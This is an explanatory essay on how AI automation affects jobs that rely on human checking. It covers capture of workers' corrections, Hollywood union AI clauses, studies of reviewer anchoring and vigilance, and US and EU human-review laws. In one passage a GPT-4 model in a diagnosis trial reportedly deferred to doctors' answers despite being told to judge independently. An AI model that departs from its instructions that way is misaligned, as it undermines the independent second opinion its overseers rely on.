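The codifier's curse is weaker where a correction contains little the model can reuse. Suppose a reviewer hears a customer's distress on the phone and approves a $200 goodwill payment. If the log contains only the amount, a model trained on it can learn that the insurer sometimes makes such payments, but not when it should. Recording the call would help, but the reviewer may also have drawn on years of experience that the call doesn't capture.

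The extraction term gives every hour of checking the same value, so the thousandth correction of a familiar mistake adds as much as the first. But in practice, engineers would expect repeated corrections to teach the model less and less.

Catalini and colleagues deal with hard tasks in a separate equation:

cost of automating a task = entropy of the task ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

Entropy here is roughly the number of uncertain things the right answer depends on. If automating a routine claim costs $2, and a dispute over who caused an accident has 50 times the entropy, automating the dispute would cost $100. An insurer would then keep a person who can settle it for $60. But if computing power doubles, the cost of automation falls to $50 and the person loses the work. By this formula, people would keep business strategy, which Catalini and colleagues give as an example of high entropy,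 for longer but not permanently.

The equation also wrongly assumes that knowledge never goes out of date. Fraudsters change their methods, and insurers change their policies. Suppose reviewers add 1,000 useful corrections a month and a tenth of the stock becomes obsolete each month. The stock levels off at 10,000 corrections. If the insurer then dismisses its reviewers, about 28% of that stock is still useful a year later. The insurer therefore has a reason to keep some people correcting the model, even after it has learned most of what they know. It may not need many, because one team's corrections can update every copy of the model.

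### How data from one job can automate another

Workers can also help to automate jobs they have never done. *Data-Driven Automation*, the theoretical paper discussed earlier, treats data as a by-product of work and allows data from one task to improve machines at another. For example, corrections to insurance claims might help a model read medical bills, and corrections to the bills might help it detect fraud in a public health programme. Even if the people who read medical bills refused to train any AI system, their work could still be automated.

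Without these spillovers, the economy in the model can remain partly automated forever if tasks can easily substitute for one another, because investment keeps flowing to the tasks that already have the most data. With them, the economy eventually automates fully as long as some chain of related tasks connects every task to every other, even if most of the links are weak. Farboodi, Koh and Xia conclude that labour "trains its own replacement". In cases where their basic model reaches full automation, wages rise at first and then stagnate.

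Automation may spread unevenly, though. If data flows freely among a core of closely related tasks but only weakly to the rest of the economy, machines may take over the core quickly while people keep doing most other work. The model also assumes that trained systems can spread across firms and that data keeps its value. Both assumptions fit general office work better than work that depends on one employer's customs or on rules that change every year.

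### Buying expertise and recording staff

Developers have started to buy experts' knowledge directly. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, so that its AI could learn work that junior bankers usually do. Mercor, an American company that recruits experts to train AI, said the same month that it paid them over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. At $85 an hour, that comes to about 17,600 hours of work a day, or some 2,200 people working eight-hour days. The work pays well, but it employs few people compared with the professions whose skills they are teaching.

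These prices are also relevant to the codifier's curse, because developers would have less reason to pay $150 an hour for new examples if ordinary work records contained everything a model needs. Another explanation is that the records exist but banks won't share them. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from their past and current jobs, after removing confidential information, which suggests that developers want material from real workplaces.

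Some companies are trying to get such material from their own staff. Reuters reported in April 2026 that Meta was installing software on American employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes for training AI agents. Unlike the former bankers, who chose to sell their knowledge, these employees supply the data while doing their usual jobs. *Data-Driven Automation* also cites press reports that companies are building virtual offices, with an email inbox and a Slack account, where AI can practise white-collar work. According to another report it cites, OpenAI expects the "entire economy" to become a "Reinforcement Learning Machine", with AI learning from recordings of professionals at their computers.

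These reports show that developers value the data and intend to automate work with it, but not that a system trained this way has replaced the people who supplied the data. Recordings of clicks may be a poor guide to what an employee was thinking, in which case the capture rate would be lower than the companies hope.

### What the Writers Guild agreement covers

Many AI vendors promise not to train general models on business customers' data without permission. This protects the employer's secrets, but the employer can usually still train a model on its employees' corrections. Workers who want a say in that need an agreement with the employer. Hollywood's unions have gone further than most in negotiating such agreements, perhaps because scripts and performances are obviously valuable as training data.

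The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, reached an agreement with the studios in April 2026 that runs until May 2030. The memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2026) requires a studio to notify the guild in writing only if an unaffiliated company pays to license scripts and uses them to train a commercial generative AI system that is open to the public. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

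The studio doesn't have to get the writers' consent or pay them. It may not have to tell the guild before it signs, because the clause applies when a studio "grants" a licence and sets no deadline for the notice. The WGA summary for members also describes a duty to give notice and a right to request discussion, but it leaves out most of the memorandum's conditions and mentions finished films and programmes as well as scripts. According to the summary, the memorandum prevails where the two differ.

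A studio could therefore train its own model on decades of scripts without triggering the notice. It could also license the scripts to a sister company, or to a firm that builds a private tool for other studios. The guild can also find out through meetings, which each company must hold with it at least twice a year, on request, to discuss the company's current and planned use of generative AI. These meetings and the talks about licences are subject to confidentiality agreements, so the guild may learn things that it can't tell its members, though they could still help it decide what to demand in 2030.

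The agreement does more to protect writers' jobs on the productions it covers. It keeps the protections writers won in 2023, which bar a studio from requiring a writer to use AI or counting AI-generated text as a writer's literary material. It also extends a staffing rule to more pay-television and big-budget streaming series from January 2027. Under this rule, the studio must employ at least two writers besides the head writer for 20 weeks of production or the whole production, whichever is shorter.

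Unlike most human-review rules, the staffing rule sets how many people work and for how long. For a 20-week production, that guarantees 40 weeks of paid work, however good the AI becomes. But the rule covers only series made entirely in the United States and Canada. It also can't stop a company outside the agreement from using a model trained on the writers' scripts to produce a series without writers.

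### Consent to a replica and the use of synthetic actors

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, secured stronger rights over copies of individual performers. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) defines a digital replica as a copy of a performer's voice or likeness made with digital technology. The 2023 contract already required producers to get a performer's consent for many uses of a replica. The new contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. More than 90% of the votes were in favour, on a turnout of about 19%, according to Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026).

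The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the new terms on replicas:

| Situation | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|
| The producer makes a replica from existing footage, without scanning the performer | The same protections as for a scanned replica |
| The producer uses a replica that it didn't create | At least a day performer's rate, and residuals (payments for reuse) if an actor would have earned them |
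| The producer uses a replica to dub a performance into another language | The performer's consent, if filming starts in July 2027 or later |
| The union is on strike | No use of the replica if it needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |
| The producer transfers a replica to another company | The producer stays responsible, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same duties in writing |

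The transfer rule comes closest to solving the problem of reuse, because the obligations follow the replica to its new owner, who must also agree to let the union take violations to arbitration. The union has to answer a transfer request within 21 days and can't unreasonably refuse, so it can't use the rule to block every sale. The rule also doesn't keep the performer at work. A performer who agrees to let a replica play a part earns money without going to the set, while another actor who might have played the part earns nothing, so consent and payment can preserve an actor's income even as the number of acting jobs falls.

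The agreement treats "synthetics" differently, meaning AI-generated characters that look like real people but resemble no identifiable performer and don't have a human voice. An earlier bulletin, SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replicas*, explains that a character voiced by a live performer isn't synthetic, and that one made to resemble an actual performer counts as a replica. It adds that a company needs a performer's consent if it puts their name and a facial feature into a prompt to create a character with that recognisable feature.

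Producers now state that they don't intend to use a synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or programme. They must show that the synthetic adds value even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. They must also notify the union and bargain with it on a strict schedule. If they break these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than an actor would have earned in the role.

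TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that people had expected the union to ask for a fixed payment equal to an actor's wage whenever a producer used a synthetic performer. The studios rejected this "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. The agreement doesn't define "significant additional value", so its strength will depend on the first arbitration rulings. The union expects the uncertainty to discourage producers, and estimates that bargaining and arbitration would take about a month.

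That delay could protect jobs even if producers often win. The usual pressure is to remove people because they slow the work down, but here removing them causes the delay. If a month's delay costs a production $200,000 and a synthetic performer would save it $50,000 in wages, the producer will hire an actor. The delay is a weaker deterrent for a producer who plans far ahead, because the wait matters less, or who wants to replace a large cast, because the possible savings are larger.

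The rules on synthetics also do little for the performers whose work trained the system. A synthetic can draw on thousands of performances without resembling any one actor closely enough to count as a replica. According to the agents' summary, the terms for licensing performances to train AI are almost the same as those for writers' work, with notice and discussion but no right to consent or payment. SAG-AFTRA can therefore make it harder for the studios to use a synthetic in a film its contract covers, but it can't use these terms to stop an outside company from making one for an advertisement or a video game.

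A union of claims handlers could ask for something like the transfer rule, requiring any office that uses a model trained on members' corrections to keep the same human check. This would be much harder to enforce because handlers can't identify their own corrections in a model trained on data from thousands of people, whereas actors can recognise their own faces. The insurer could also switch to a general-purpose model that wasn't trained on those corrections. Catalini and colleagues expect growing public knowledge to make this easier by allowing firms to automate tasks without private data. Handlers would therefore have the most bargaining power while their corrections are still hard to replace.

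## Whether better design can keep the person useful

A company has less reason to replace reviewers who catch mistakes that its AI misses. Changes to the software or to the way an office organises work might help reviewers catch them. Each change addresses a particular problem: reviewers stay too close to the AI's answer, stop paying attention, get more cases than they can handle, or lose skill for lack of practice. Most of these changes take time, which employers have to pay for but which can also create work.

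### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The usual remedy for anchoring is to make the worker record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers from the start, while the others saw them only after entering their own, which they could then revise.

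When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flag at once agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. Judging first therefore seems to have made the radiologists less likely to anchor on the AI's answer, and it took no longer, at about 190 seconds per X-ray in both groups. But it didn't improve accuracy, which was 90% for those who judged first, 91% for the others and 94% for the AI alone. Those who judged first changed only 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed.

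Doctors in a later trial were more willing to revise their answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 that pointed out where its diagnosis differed from the doctor's. Doctors who judged first scored 75% before they saw the AI's view and 82% afterwards. Those who could use the AI from the beginning scored 85% and finished each case about a minute sooner, but both differences could be due to chance. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group. It also seemed to be influenced by the doctors' answers, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently first. An employer who wants two separate opinions should probably keep the worker's answer from the AI, as well as the AI's from the worker.

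The extra staff time depends on how long handlers spend on the first judgement. If the handlers in the 12,000-claim office spent 30 minutes on every file before seeing the AI's answer, the office would need all 40 of its former staff and the AI would save no labour. A one-minute provisional decision would add 200 hours of work a month, which would require 1.3 workers on top of the 4 who review the AI's drafts, but a minute may be too short to form an opinion worth recording.

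### Making people look again

Other designs, called "cognitive forcing functions", try to stop people accepting a suggestion without thinking about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people recruited online, who had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they could see the suggestion.

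When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They picked the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8%. But people who had no AI got 49% of the same cases right, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Over all the meals, the forcing groups did no better than the others (57% against 56%), which suggests they also rejected some good advice.

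A 30-second wait on every claim would add 100 hours a month, or two thirds of a job. An employer would gain little by paying for that time unless the AI's mistakes cost much more than the good suggestions people wrongly reject.

### Planting known errors

Attention tends to lapse when mistakes are rare. Many countries require airports to counter this with threat image projection, in which software adds an X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a real bag. Anyone who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

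Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in a tenth of the real searches. When the researchers mixed 50 searches with planted targets into 150 real ones, the share of real targets the students found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. In another experiment, some students saw only one of the two letters as a planted target, and they got no better at finding the other.

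Planted errors have a serious limitation in office work. They may keep reviewers alert to mistakes somebody has already thought of, but an improving AI system leaves mostly unfamiliar ones. The fakes also have to be convincing. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) points out that some projected threats look unrealistic. A reviewer who can recognise a fake could pass the test without checking real cases any better.

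The measure takes little work, though. If the AI gets 0.5% of claims wrong, each of the four reviewers sees 15 real errors among 3,000 claims a month. Planting another 30 would triple the number of errors and take each reviewer 90 minutes a month. Somebody would also have to write the false claims and make sure none are paid.

Planting errors also lets an employer measure what share of errors each reviewer catches, which it needs to know to judge whether the check is worth its cost. If they miss most errors, the employer could retrain the reviewers, but it could also conclude that it doesn't need them.

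### Limiting the pace and the time at the screen

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they take a 10-minute break or rotate to another task. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) studied the limit for four months at an international airport, comparing 19 screeners who kept to 20 minutes with 22 who could continue for up to an hour. In the second group, detection of planted threats fell over time only when bags came at a high rate, because the screeners sped up. These screeners could stop when tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the study may understate the effect of a compulsory hour.

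Buser and colleagues also describe an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute found 94% of planted threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Detection didn't fall when screeners worked more slowly. In a simulation by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), screeners did not get worse over an hour, with or without breaks, although those without breaks reported more distress. People who read mammograms mostly improved during a session, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, perhaps partly because they could look at each image for as long as they needed.

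Pace therefore seems to matter more than session length. It may matter even more when AI gives advice, since *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts relied more on an AI's estimates under time pressure.

A cap on pace would also create more jobs than most of these measures. Reviewers who take 3 minutes per claim get through 20 an hour. A limit of 10 an hour would double the hours needed each month from 600 to 1,200 and the staff from 4 to 8. Breaks of 10 minutes in every half hour would raise the staff from 4 to 6. Rotation costs less if the office has other useful work to give people, but then it creates fewer jobs.

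None of these studies tested a cap on the review of AI decisions, and reviewers with six minutes per claim might still decide in three. The airport evidence suggests that careful work takes longer. CASRA's *September 2024 publication on remote versus local cabin baggage screening* reports that screeners in a separate remote room detected more prohibited items than those at the checkpoint but needed more time.

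### Regular work without AI

Regular practice is the obvious remedy for skill decay, but how much people need is unknown. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people who took back an automated task for ten minutes caught more of the automation's failures afterward. This suggests that brief practice helps people stay attentive, but ten minutes in a simulator can't show whether practice preserves a skill over years.

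Suppose the claims office has people decide one claim in ten without AI, at 30 minutes each, and review the rest for 3 minutes:

1,200 claims × 30 minutes = 600 hours

10,800 claims × 3 minutes = 540 hours

The total is 1,140 hours a month, so the office would need about 7.6 workers, nearly twice the 4 it had before. Each would decide about 158 claims a month unaided, which is plenty of practice.

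The extra 540 hours would cost $32,400 a month at the $60 an hour used earlier. If each missed error costs $500, the practice would have to help reviewers catch 65 more errors a month to pay for itself. With an AI error rate of 4%, the 10,800 reviewed claims contain 432 errors, so reviewers would have to catch another 15% of them, which might be possible. With an error rate of 0.5%, the claims contain only 54 errors, so the savings from caught errors couldn't cover the cost of practice even if reviewers went from catching none of them to catching all of them.

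The employer would then need another reason to pay. It might want staff who can process claims when the system fails, or who can train their successors. It could also use the practice claims to test the AI's error rate, if the AI decided them too and staff didn't see its answers first.

Having staff decide fewer claims without AI would take less of their time. At one claim in 50, the total would be 708 hours, or 4.7 workers, each with about 50 practice claims a month. If the AI is more accurate than people, fewer customers would also get a worse decision so that staff can practise.

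### What developers build and what employers organise

Mitchell and colleagues combine most of these measures into one programme. They argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and that developers and employers currently leave users to deal with this alone. Their proposals divide the work roughly as follows:

| Aim | What developers would build | What employers would organise |
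|---|---|---|
| Independent judgement | A step that records the user's view first, and a choice of whether and when to see the AI's answer | Reviewers who know the work and don't benefit from approving it |
| Attention | Limits on what an agent may do without approval, related actions grouped into one review, and automatic checks of whatever needs no judgement | Breaks, rotation and shifts |
| Skill and critical thinking | Questions at important moments, such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind | Regular work without AI, and training in how AI goes wrong |

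Both would also watch for signs that review is getting worse, such as reviewers spending less time on each case while approving just as many. A reviewer who missed planted errors might get a break, a different task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge performance. It may also distort the behaviour it measures, since reviewers who know their boss counts overrides can override more often.

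They consider the objection that better tools will be enough, and reply that no interface can make up for sessions that are too long or reviewers who don't know the work. An experiment on AI agents gives some support to this reply. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

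The full programme is also untested. Mitchell and colleagues propose it in a position paper, and the research they cite mostly examines one measure at a time. Their hardest proposal for employers may be to drop output targets that discourage careful review, because many firms adopt AI to increase output.

### A test to apply before automating

Employers could also consider what they would lose before they remove a person. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a protocol for this. They work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, though the protocol isn't the bank's official policy. An employer asks five questions about a role in order and stops at the first one the role fails:

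| Question | Outcome if the role fails |
|---|---|
| Would automation bring a net benefit of at least 15%? | Keep the person |
| Is the risk of losing hard-to-record knowledge acceptable? | Keep the person |
| Could the firm still cope with failures and new threats? | Keep the person |
| Is the legal and regulatory risk acceptable? | AI acts and a person supervises |
| Would customers and staff still trust the firm? | AI assists and a person decides |

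The last four questions each produce a risk score from 0 to 1, and a role fails at 0.70. For example,

knowledge risk = 0.4 × (1 − share of the judgement that can be written down) + 0.3 × difficulty of rebuilding the knowledge + 0.3 × importance of the role

With hypothetical scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the risk is 0.32 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.80, so the firm keeps the person. A role that passes all five questions still gets a human supervisor if the weighted average of its four risks is 0.60 or more, as it would be for a role that scores 0.65 on all four risks.

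Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply the protocol to four stylised roles, each with a 50% saving from automation. The protocol assigns invoice entry to automation, keeps people in charge of sorting technical incidents and reviewing system designs, and gives AI a supporting role in coaching managers. These examples show how the protocol works but not whether it leads to better decisions. A comparison with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet. The protocol's weights come from discussions within the lab, and two analysts could score the same role differently.

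Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also warn that a firm could adjust the settings to justify cuts it already wanted. Their "automation debt" warning appears when a firm automates 80% or more of the working time in a process. Another weakness is that this warning disappears if regulation requires a human in the loop at any step, so a doctor who signs denials in 1.2 seconds could be enough to remove it.

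### When people remove the friction

Measures that slow people down may not last. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the prompts that best reduce over-reliance are often the ones people find most frustrating, and that too much disruption can worsen performance. Reviewers who must explain every approval may paste in the same sentence each time. Experienced programmers often switch off their coding agents' requests for approval. Employers also have a reason to remove these measures, because they pay for the delay.

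The best response is to interrupt people only when their judgement is likely to matter. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied such a system among 461,818 women in Germany. The radiologist read each mammogram first, and an alert appeared only if the radiologist saw nothing suspicious but the AI classified the image as highly suspicious.

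Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations, or 0.9%. They accepted about half of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Examinations with an alert took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for those the AI had left unmarked. If each alert added 69 seconds, the total would be about 43 hours, or roughly 13 minutes for each cancer found.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists using the system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and didn't call more women back for tests. Radiologists chose when to use the system, so the study wasn't randomised. The system also marked 59% of the examinations as normal before anyone read them, so the radiologists' first judgement wasn't fully independent.

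Reviewers may need help to work this selectively. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee an AI system that marked tests began by marking all the tests themselves. They later suggested focusing on unusual answers, extreme scores and students who had failed by a few points. This would take much less time, so it would provide less work.

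### Whether any design also preserves jobs

None of these experiments measured employment, and the mammography results suggest that good design can reduce the need for people. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI marked as normal, 56.7% of the total. The system would still have found 16.7% more cancers than ordinary screening. German screening rules call for two radiologists to read every examination, so the study didn't remove any readers.

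A British study supports the same conclusion. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated replacing the second reader with Google's AI and found that reading time would fall by 32% and cancer detection would rise by 17.7%.

The measures with the best evidence, planted errors and alerts limited to strong disagreements, take very little of anyone's time. A slower pace and regular work without AI would create far more jobs, but it is much less certain that employers would gain enough to pay for them. Europe's airports observe the 20-minute limit because the law requires it. After a four-month study, Buser and colleagues recommended considering 30 or 40 minutes instead, partly because longer sessions could make staffing easier.

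## Whether laws and collective agreements hold the role in place

A law or a union contract can make an employer keep a human role that costs more than it saves. But most of the new American laws and bills require a person to take part without setting how many people an employer must pay, or for how much time. Khan sorts them into four types, which give the person different amounts of power:

| Type of rule | Who the person is | Time to disagree | Authority to disagree |
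|---|---|---|---|
| Simple review | Sometimes any employee, sometimes a physician or official | Not set | Seldom spelled out |
| Worker in command | The worker who uses the system | Not set | Yes |
| Independent evaluation | A manager or investigator | Implied, since the person must gather evidence | Yes |
| Reserved tasks | Usually a trained professional | Not set | Yes, because the person does the task |

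### Review by a person

Virginia's HB 1642, enacted in 2025, is one of the simplest laws requiring human involvement. It bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions, such as sentencing and parole, without a human involved. It applies to judges and officials who already held these jobs, and it doesn't set how long they must spend on a case. Under Kentucky's SB 4, from the same year, human review of a public agency's algorithmic decisions depends on the risk or the use.

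Weaker bills only require a company to report whether a person reviews its decisions. Others drop the duty to disclose AI use once a person has reviewed the document, so a clinic could avoid disclosure by having an employee glance at each AI-written letter. Khan warns that a cursory review can become a way to avoid the rules.

Washington's SB 5395, passed in 2026, is stricter about who does the review, requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. But it doesn't set a minimum review time, and Cigna's doctors worked under similar rules in other states.

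The number of denials also limits how much work there is for human reviewers. If an insurer decides 12,000 requests a month and its AI marks a tenth of them for denial, a physician has 1,200 to review. At four minutes each, that takes 80 hours a month, about half of one physician's job. The insurer can approve the other 10,800 requests without human review.

### Authority to overrule the machine

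Worker-in-command bills would give workers power over an AI system's output as well as a role in the process. The federal Right to Override Act, introduced in 2025, would let healthcare workers override a clinical system's output when they judge this best for the patient. The original version of a New York bill, SB 8451, would have let media workers approve, reject or change any AI-generated content in the newsroom.

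California's AB 2575 shows how much protection workers need before they can safely override an AI system. The March 2026 version barred employers from retaliating against a patient care worker for overriding the system, or for asking to, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 2575* (2026). By late April, the bill also required employers to give workers a written notice about the system. It stopped developers from avoiding liability by arguing that the worker should have overridden the output, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). This addresses the worry that protecting nurses from blame would leave an injured patient with nobody to sue.

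The California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation sponsored AB 2575. Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed it because they thought its definition of AI could cover tools that are already regulated and widely used, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026). The legislature passed the bill, but GovBuddy's bill tracker lists it as vetoed (*AB 2575*, 2026).

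Another California bill from 2026, SB 1011, was written to give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version also prohibited performance targets that might push workers into accepting the model's recommendations. The removal of that clause matters because targets can make the authority hard to use. Suppose a worker has to handle 20 cases an hour, or one every three minutes. If an override takes ten minutes because the worker has to document the reasons, each one puts the worker more than two cases behind, so the worker can't override the model often without missing the target.

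None of these bills specifies how many workers must have this authority. One operator who can override the system controlling a whole plant has as much legal power as ten would.

### Evidence gathered by a person

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer relied mainly on the system, a person has to review and corroborate the decision, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). Employees can find out whether AI was used against them and ask for the data behind the decision. Khan considers the corroboration duty especially important because reviewers have to compile their own evidence about the worker.

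Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version of the bill in October 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" that would cover even the most innocuous tools, HR Dive reported. The 2026 version passed the Senate 28 to 10 and the Assembly 53 to 14, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. It appears to have become law, since *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed limits on using AI to fire workers.

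Of the four types, a duty to gather evidence comes closest to guaranteeing hours of human work. But those hours go to managers, and there are few cases. If an employer with 10,000 workers has 300 disciplinary cases a year and each takes five hours, the total is 1,500 hours, less than one full-time job. SB 947 also protects workers from being dismissed on the basis of an algorithm's evaluation of them. Its main provisions would do little for workers whose department closes because AI now does its work, since the employer isn't evaluating anyone in that case.

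Lawmakers could apply the same duty to ordinary decisions. A Washington bill, SB 5956, would do so in schools by barring them from disciplining a student based on an algorithm's prediction without an independent human investigation. In a claims office, such a duty would preserve most of the jobs but cancel most of the saving from AI.

### Tasks that only people may do

Other laws and bills name work that AI is not allowed to take over. An Illinois nursing bill, SB 3702, lists nursing assessments, care plans and decisions on triage, admission, discharge and transfer. Rhode Island's S 2197, which passed in 2026, prohibits AI from replacing therapeutic functions in mental healthcare but allows it to support them. A Texas law from 2025, SB 815, prohibits insurers from using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits.

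The Texas rule is stricter than Washington's because a physician can't simply approve a denial that the machine has already made. But it won't necessarily create much work for doctors. A Texas insurer might just pay for cheap tests, as Cigna often did before PxDx, which would be good for patients but leave doctors nothing to review.

California legislators also sent Newsom AB 1979, a bill on clinical work. It would stop AI from independently performing any function the law reserves for licensed professionals, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026). The bill would also stop AI from directing unlicensed staff to do such work. Without the second rule, a hospital could keep a person at the bedside but replace a nurse with a cheaper worker who follows the software's instructions.

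The word "independently" still allows for help. Suppose a nurse takes 20 minutes to assess a patient, but can finish in five when AI drafts the assessment. The nurse still performs the reserved task, but the hospital needs only a quarter of the nursing hours for it. Reserving a task therefore protects a profession's claim to the work better than it protects the number of people employed to do it.

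### Who would enforce these rules

These laws differ in who can act on a breach. A defendant in Virginia can object in court to the use of an AI prediction. Licensing boards would enforce AB 1979, and they can threaten a doctor's career but have much less power over a software company. Under SB 947, a worker who has been disciplined can ask for the data and check it for mistakes.

All of them care about the decision and have little reason to care about staffing. A patient who learns that a doctor actually considered their claim has no reason to ask how many doctors the insurer employs. A union does have a reason to care about staffing, but these rules mostly contain no staffing requirement it could enforce.

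### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act covers more industries than any of the American laws. Article 14 requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

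This guarantees authority more clearly than most American bills do, but it doesn't set a minimum time per case or a number of overseers. It also doesn't generally require a human in the loop; a human on the loop may be enough, so one overseer could cover thousands of decisions. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. Some police and border uses are exempt from this rule.

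High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of health insurance, but not deciding whether to pay for spoiled food. National authorities can fine companies that break these duties up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

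An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, but only if they ask for it. If a company made 12,000 such decisions a month, 2% of the customers asked, and each review took 30 minutes, the reviews would take 120 hours a month, less than one full-time job. Khan raises the same issue about American bills, some of which provide a person by default and others only on request.

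### Rules that set the size of a crew

Transport rules have required people for much longer, and they usually specify how many. A railroad that must put two people on each train needs 200 crew members for 100 trains, however good the automation becomes.

The locomotive fireman is a clear case of a role that outlived its original work. On a steam engine, the fireman shovelled coal and tended the boiler. Diesel engines needed neither, but under a 1937 agreement, American railroads kept a fireman on most of them. The unions argued that a second person in the cab made trains safer, and the railroads called the job "featherbedding", or paying people for unnecessary work. In 1963 Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration to prevent a national strike. The arbitrators let railroads eliminate about 90% of firemen's posts in freight and yard service, mostly as the firemen holding them left.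 The two sides settled the rest of the dispute in 1972.

The agreement kept the role for about 25 years before the arbitrators' award, long enough for many firemen to finish their careers. The unions' power to stop the trains sustained it until the government stepped in to keep them running.

Freight crews kept shrinking, from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s. The fight over the last two centered on safety after 2013, when a parked oil train that one person had been running rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates safety on American railroads, proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, although it conceded that it had no conclusive data showing that one-person crews were less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 under a new administration. A federal court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and in 2024, after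 another change of administration, the agency issued a rule that requires two people on most trains, with exceptions. In the meantime, union contracts and some state laws had kept the second person on board.

A crew rule doesn't set the number of trains a railroad runs. If the railroad joins two trains into one, it can move the same freight with half the crew, and American railroads have been running longer trains for years.

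Airlines eliminated the flight engineer's job more quickly. Flight engineers monitored the engines and other systems on large airliners. Pilots' unions wanted to keep a third person in newer jets, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly them safely. Airlines bought aircraft designed for two, and the job disappeared as they retired their older planes.

The two-pilot minimum has stayed in place since then. Manufacturers have explored leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise, but a study for the European Union's aviation regulator concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two. A second pilot can take over if the first falls ill and can catch the first's mistakes, however much of the flying the computer does. Passengers, unions and regulators all have reasons to support the rule, while fewer groups have reason to support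 requiring a second person to read insurance claims.

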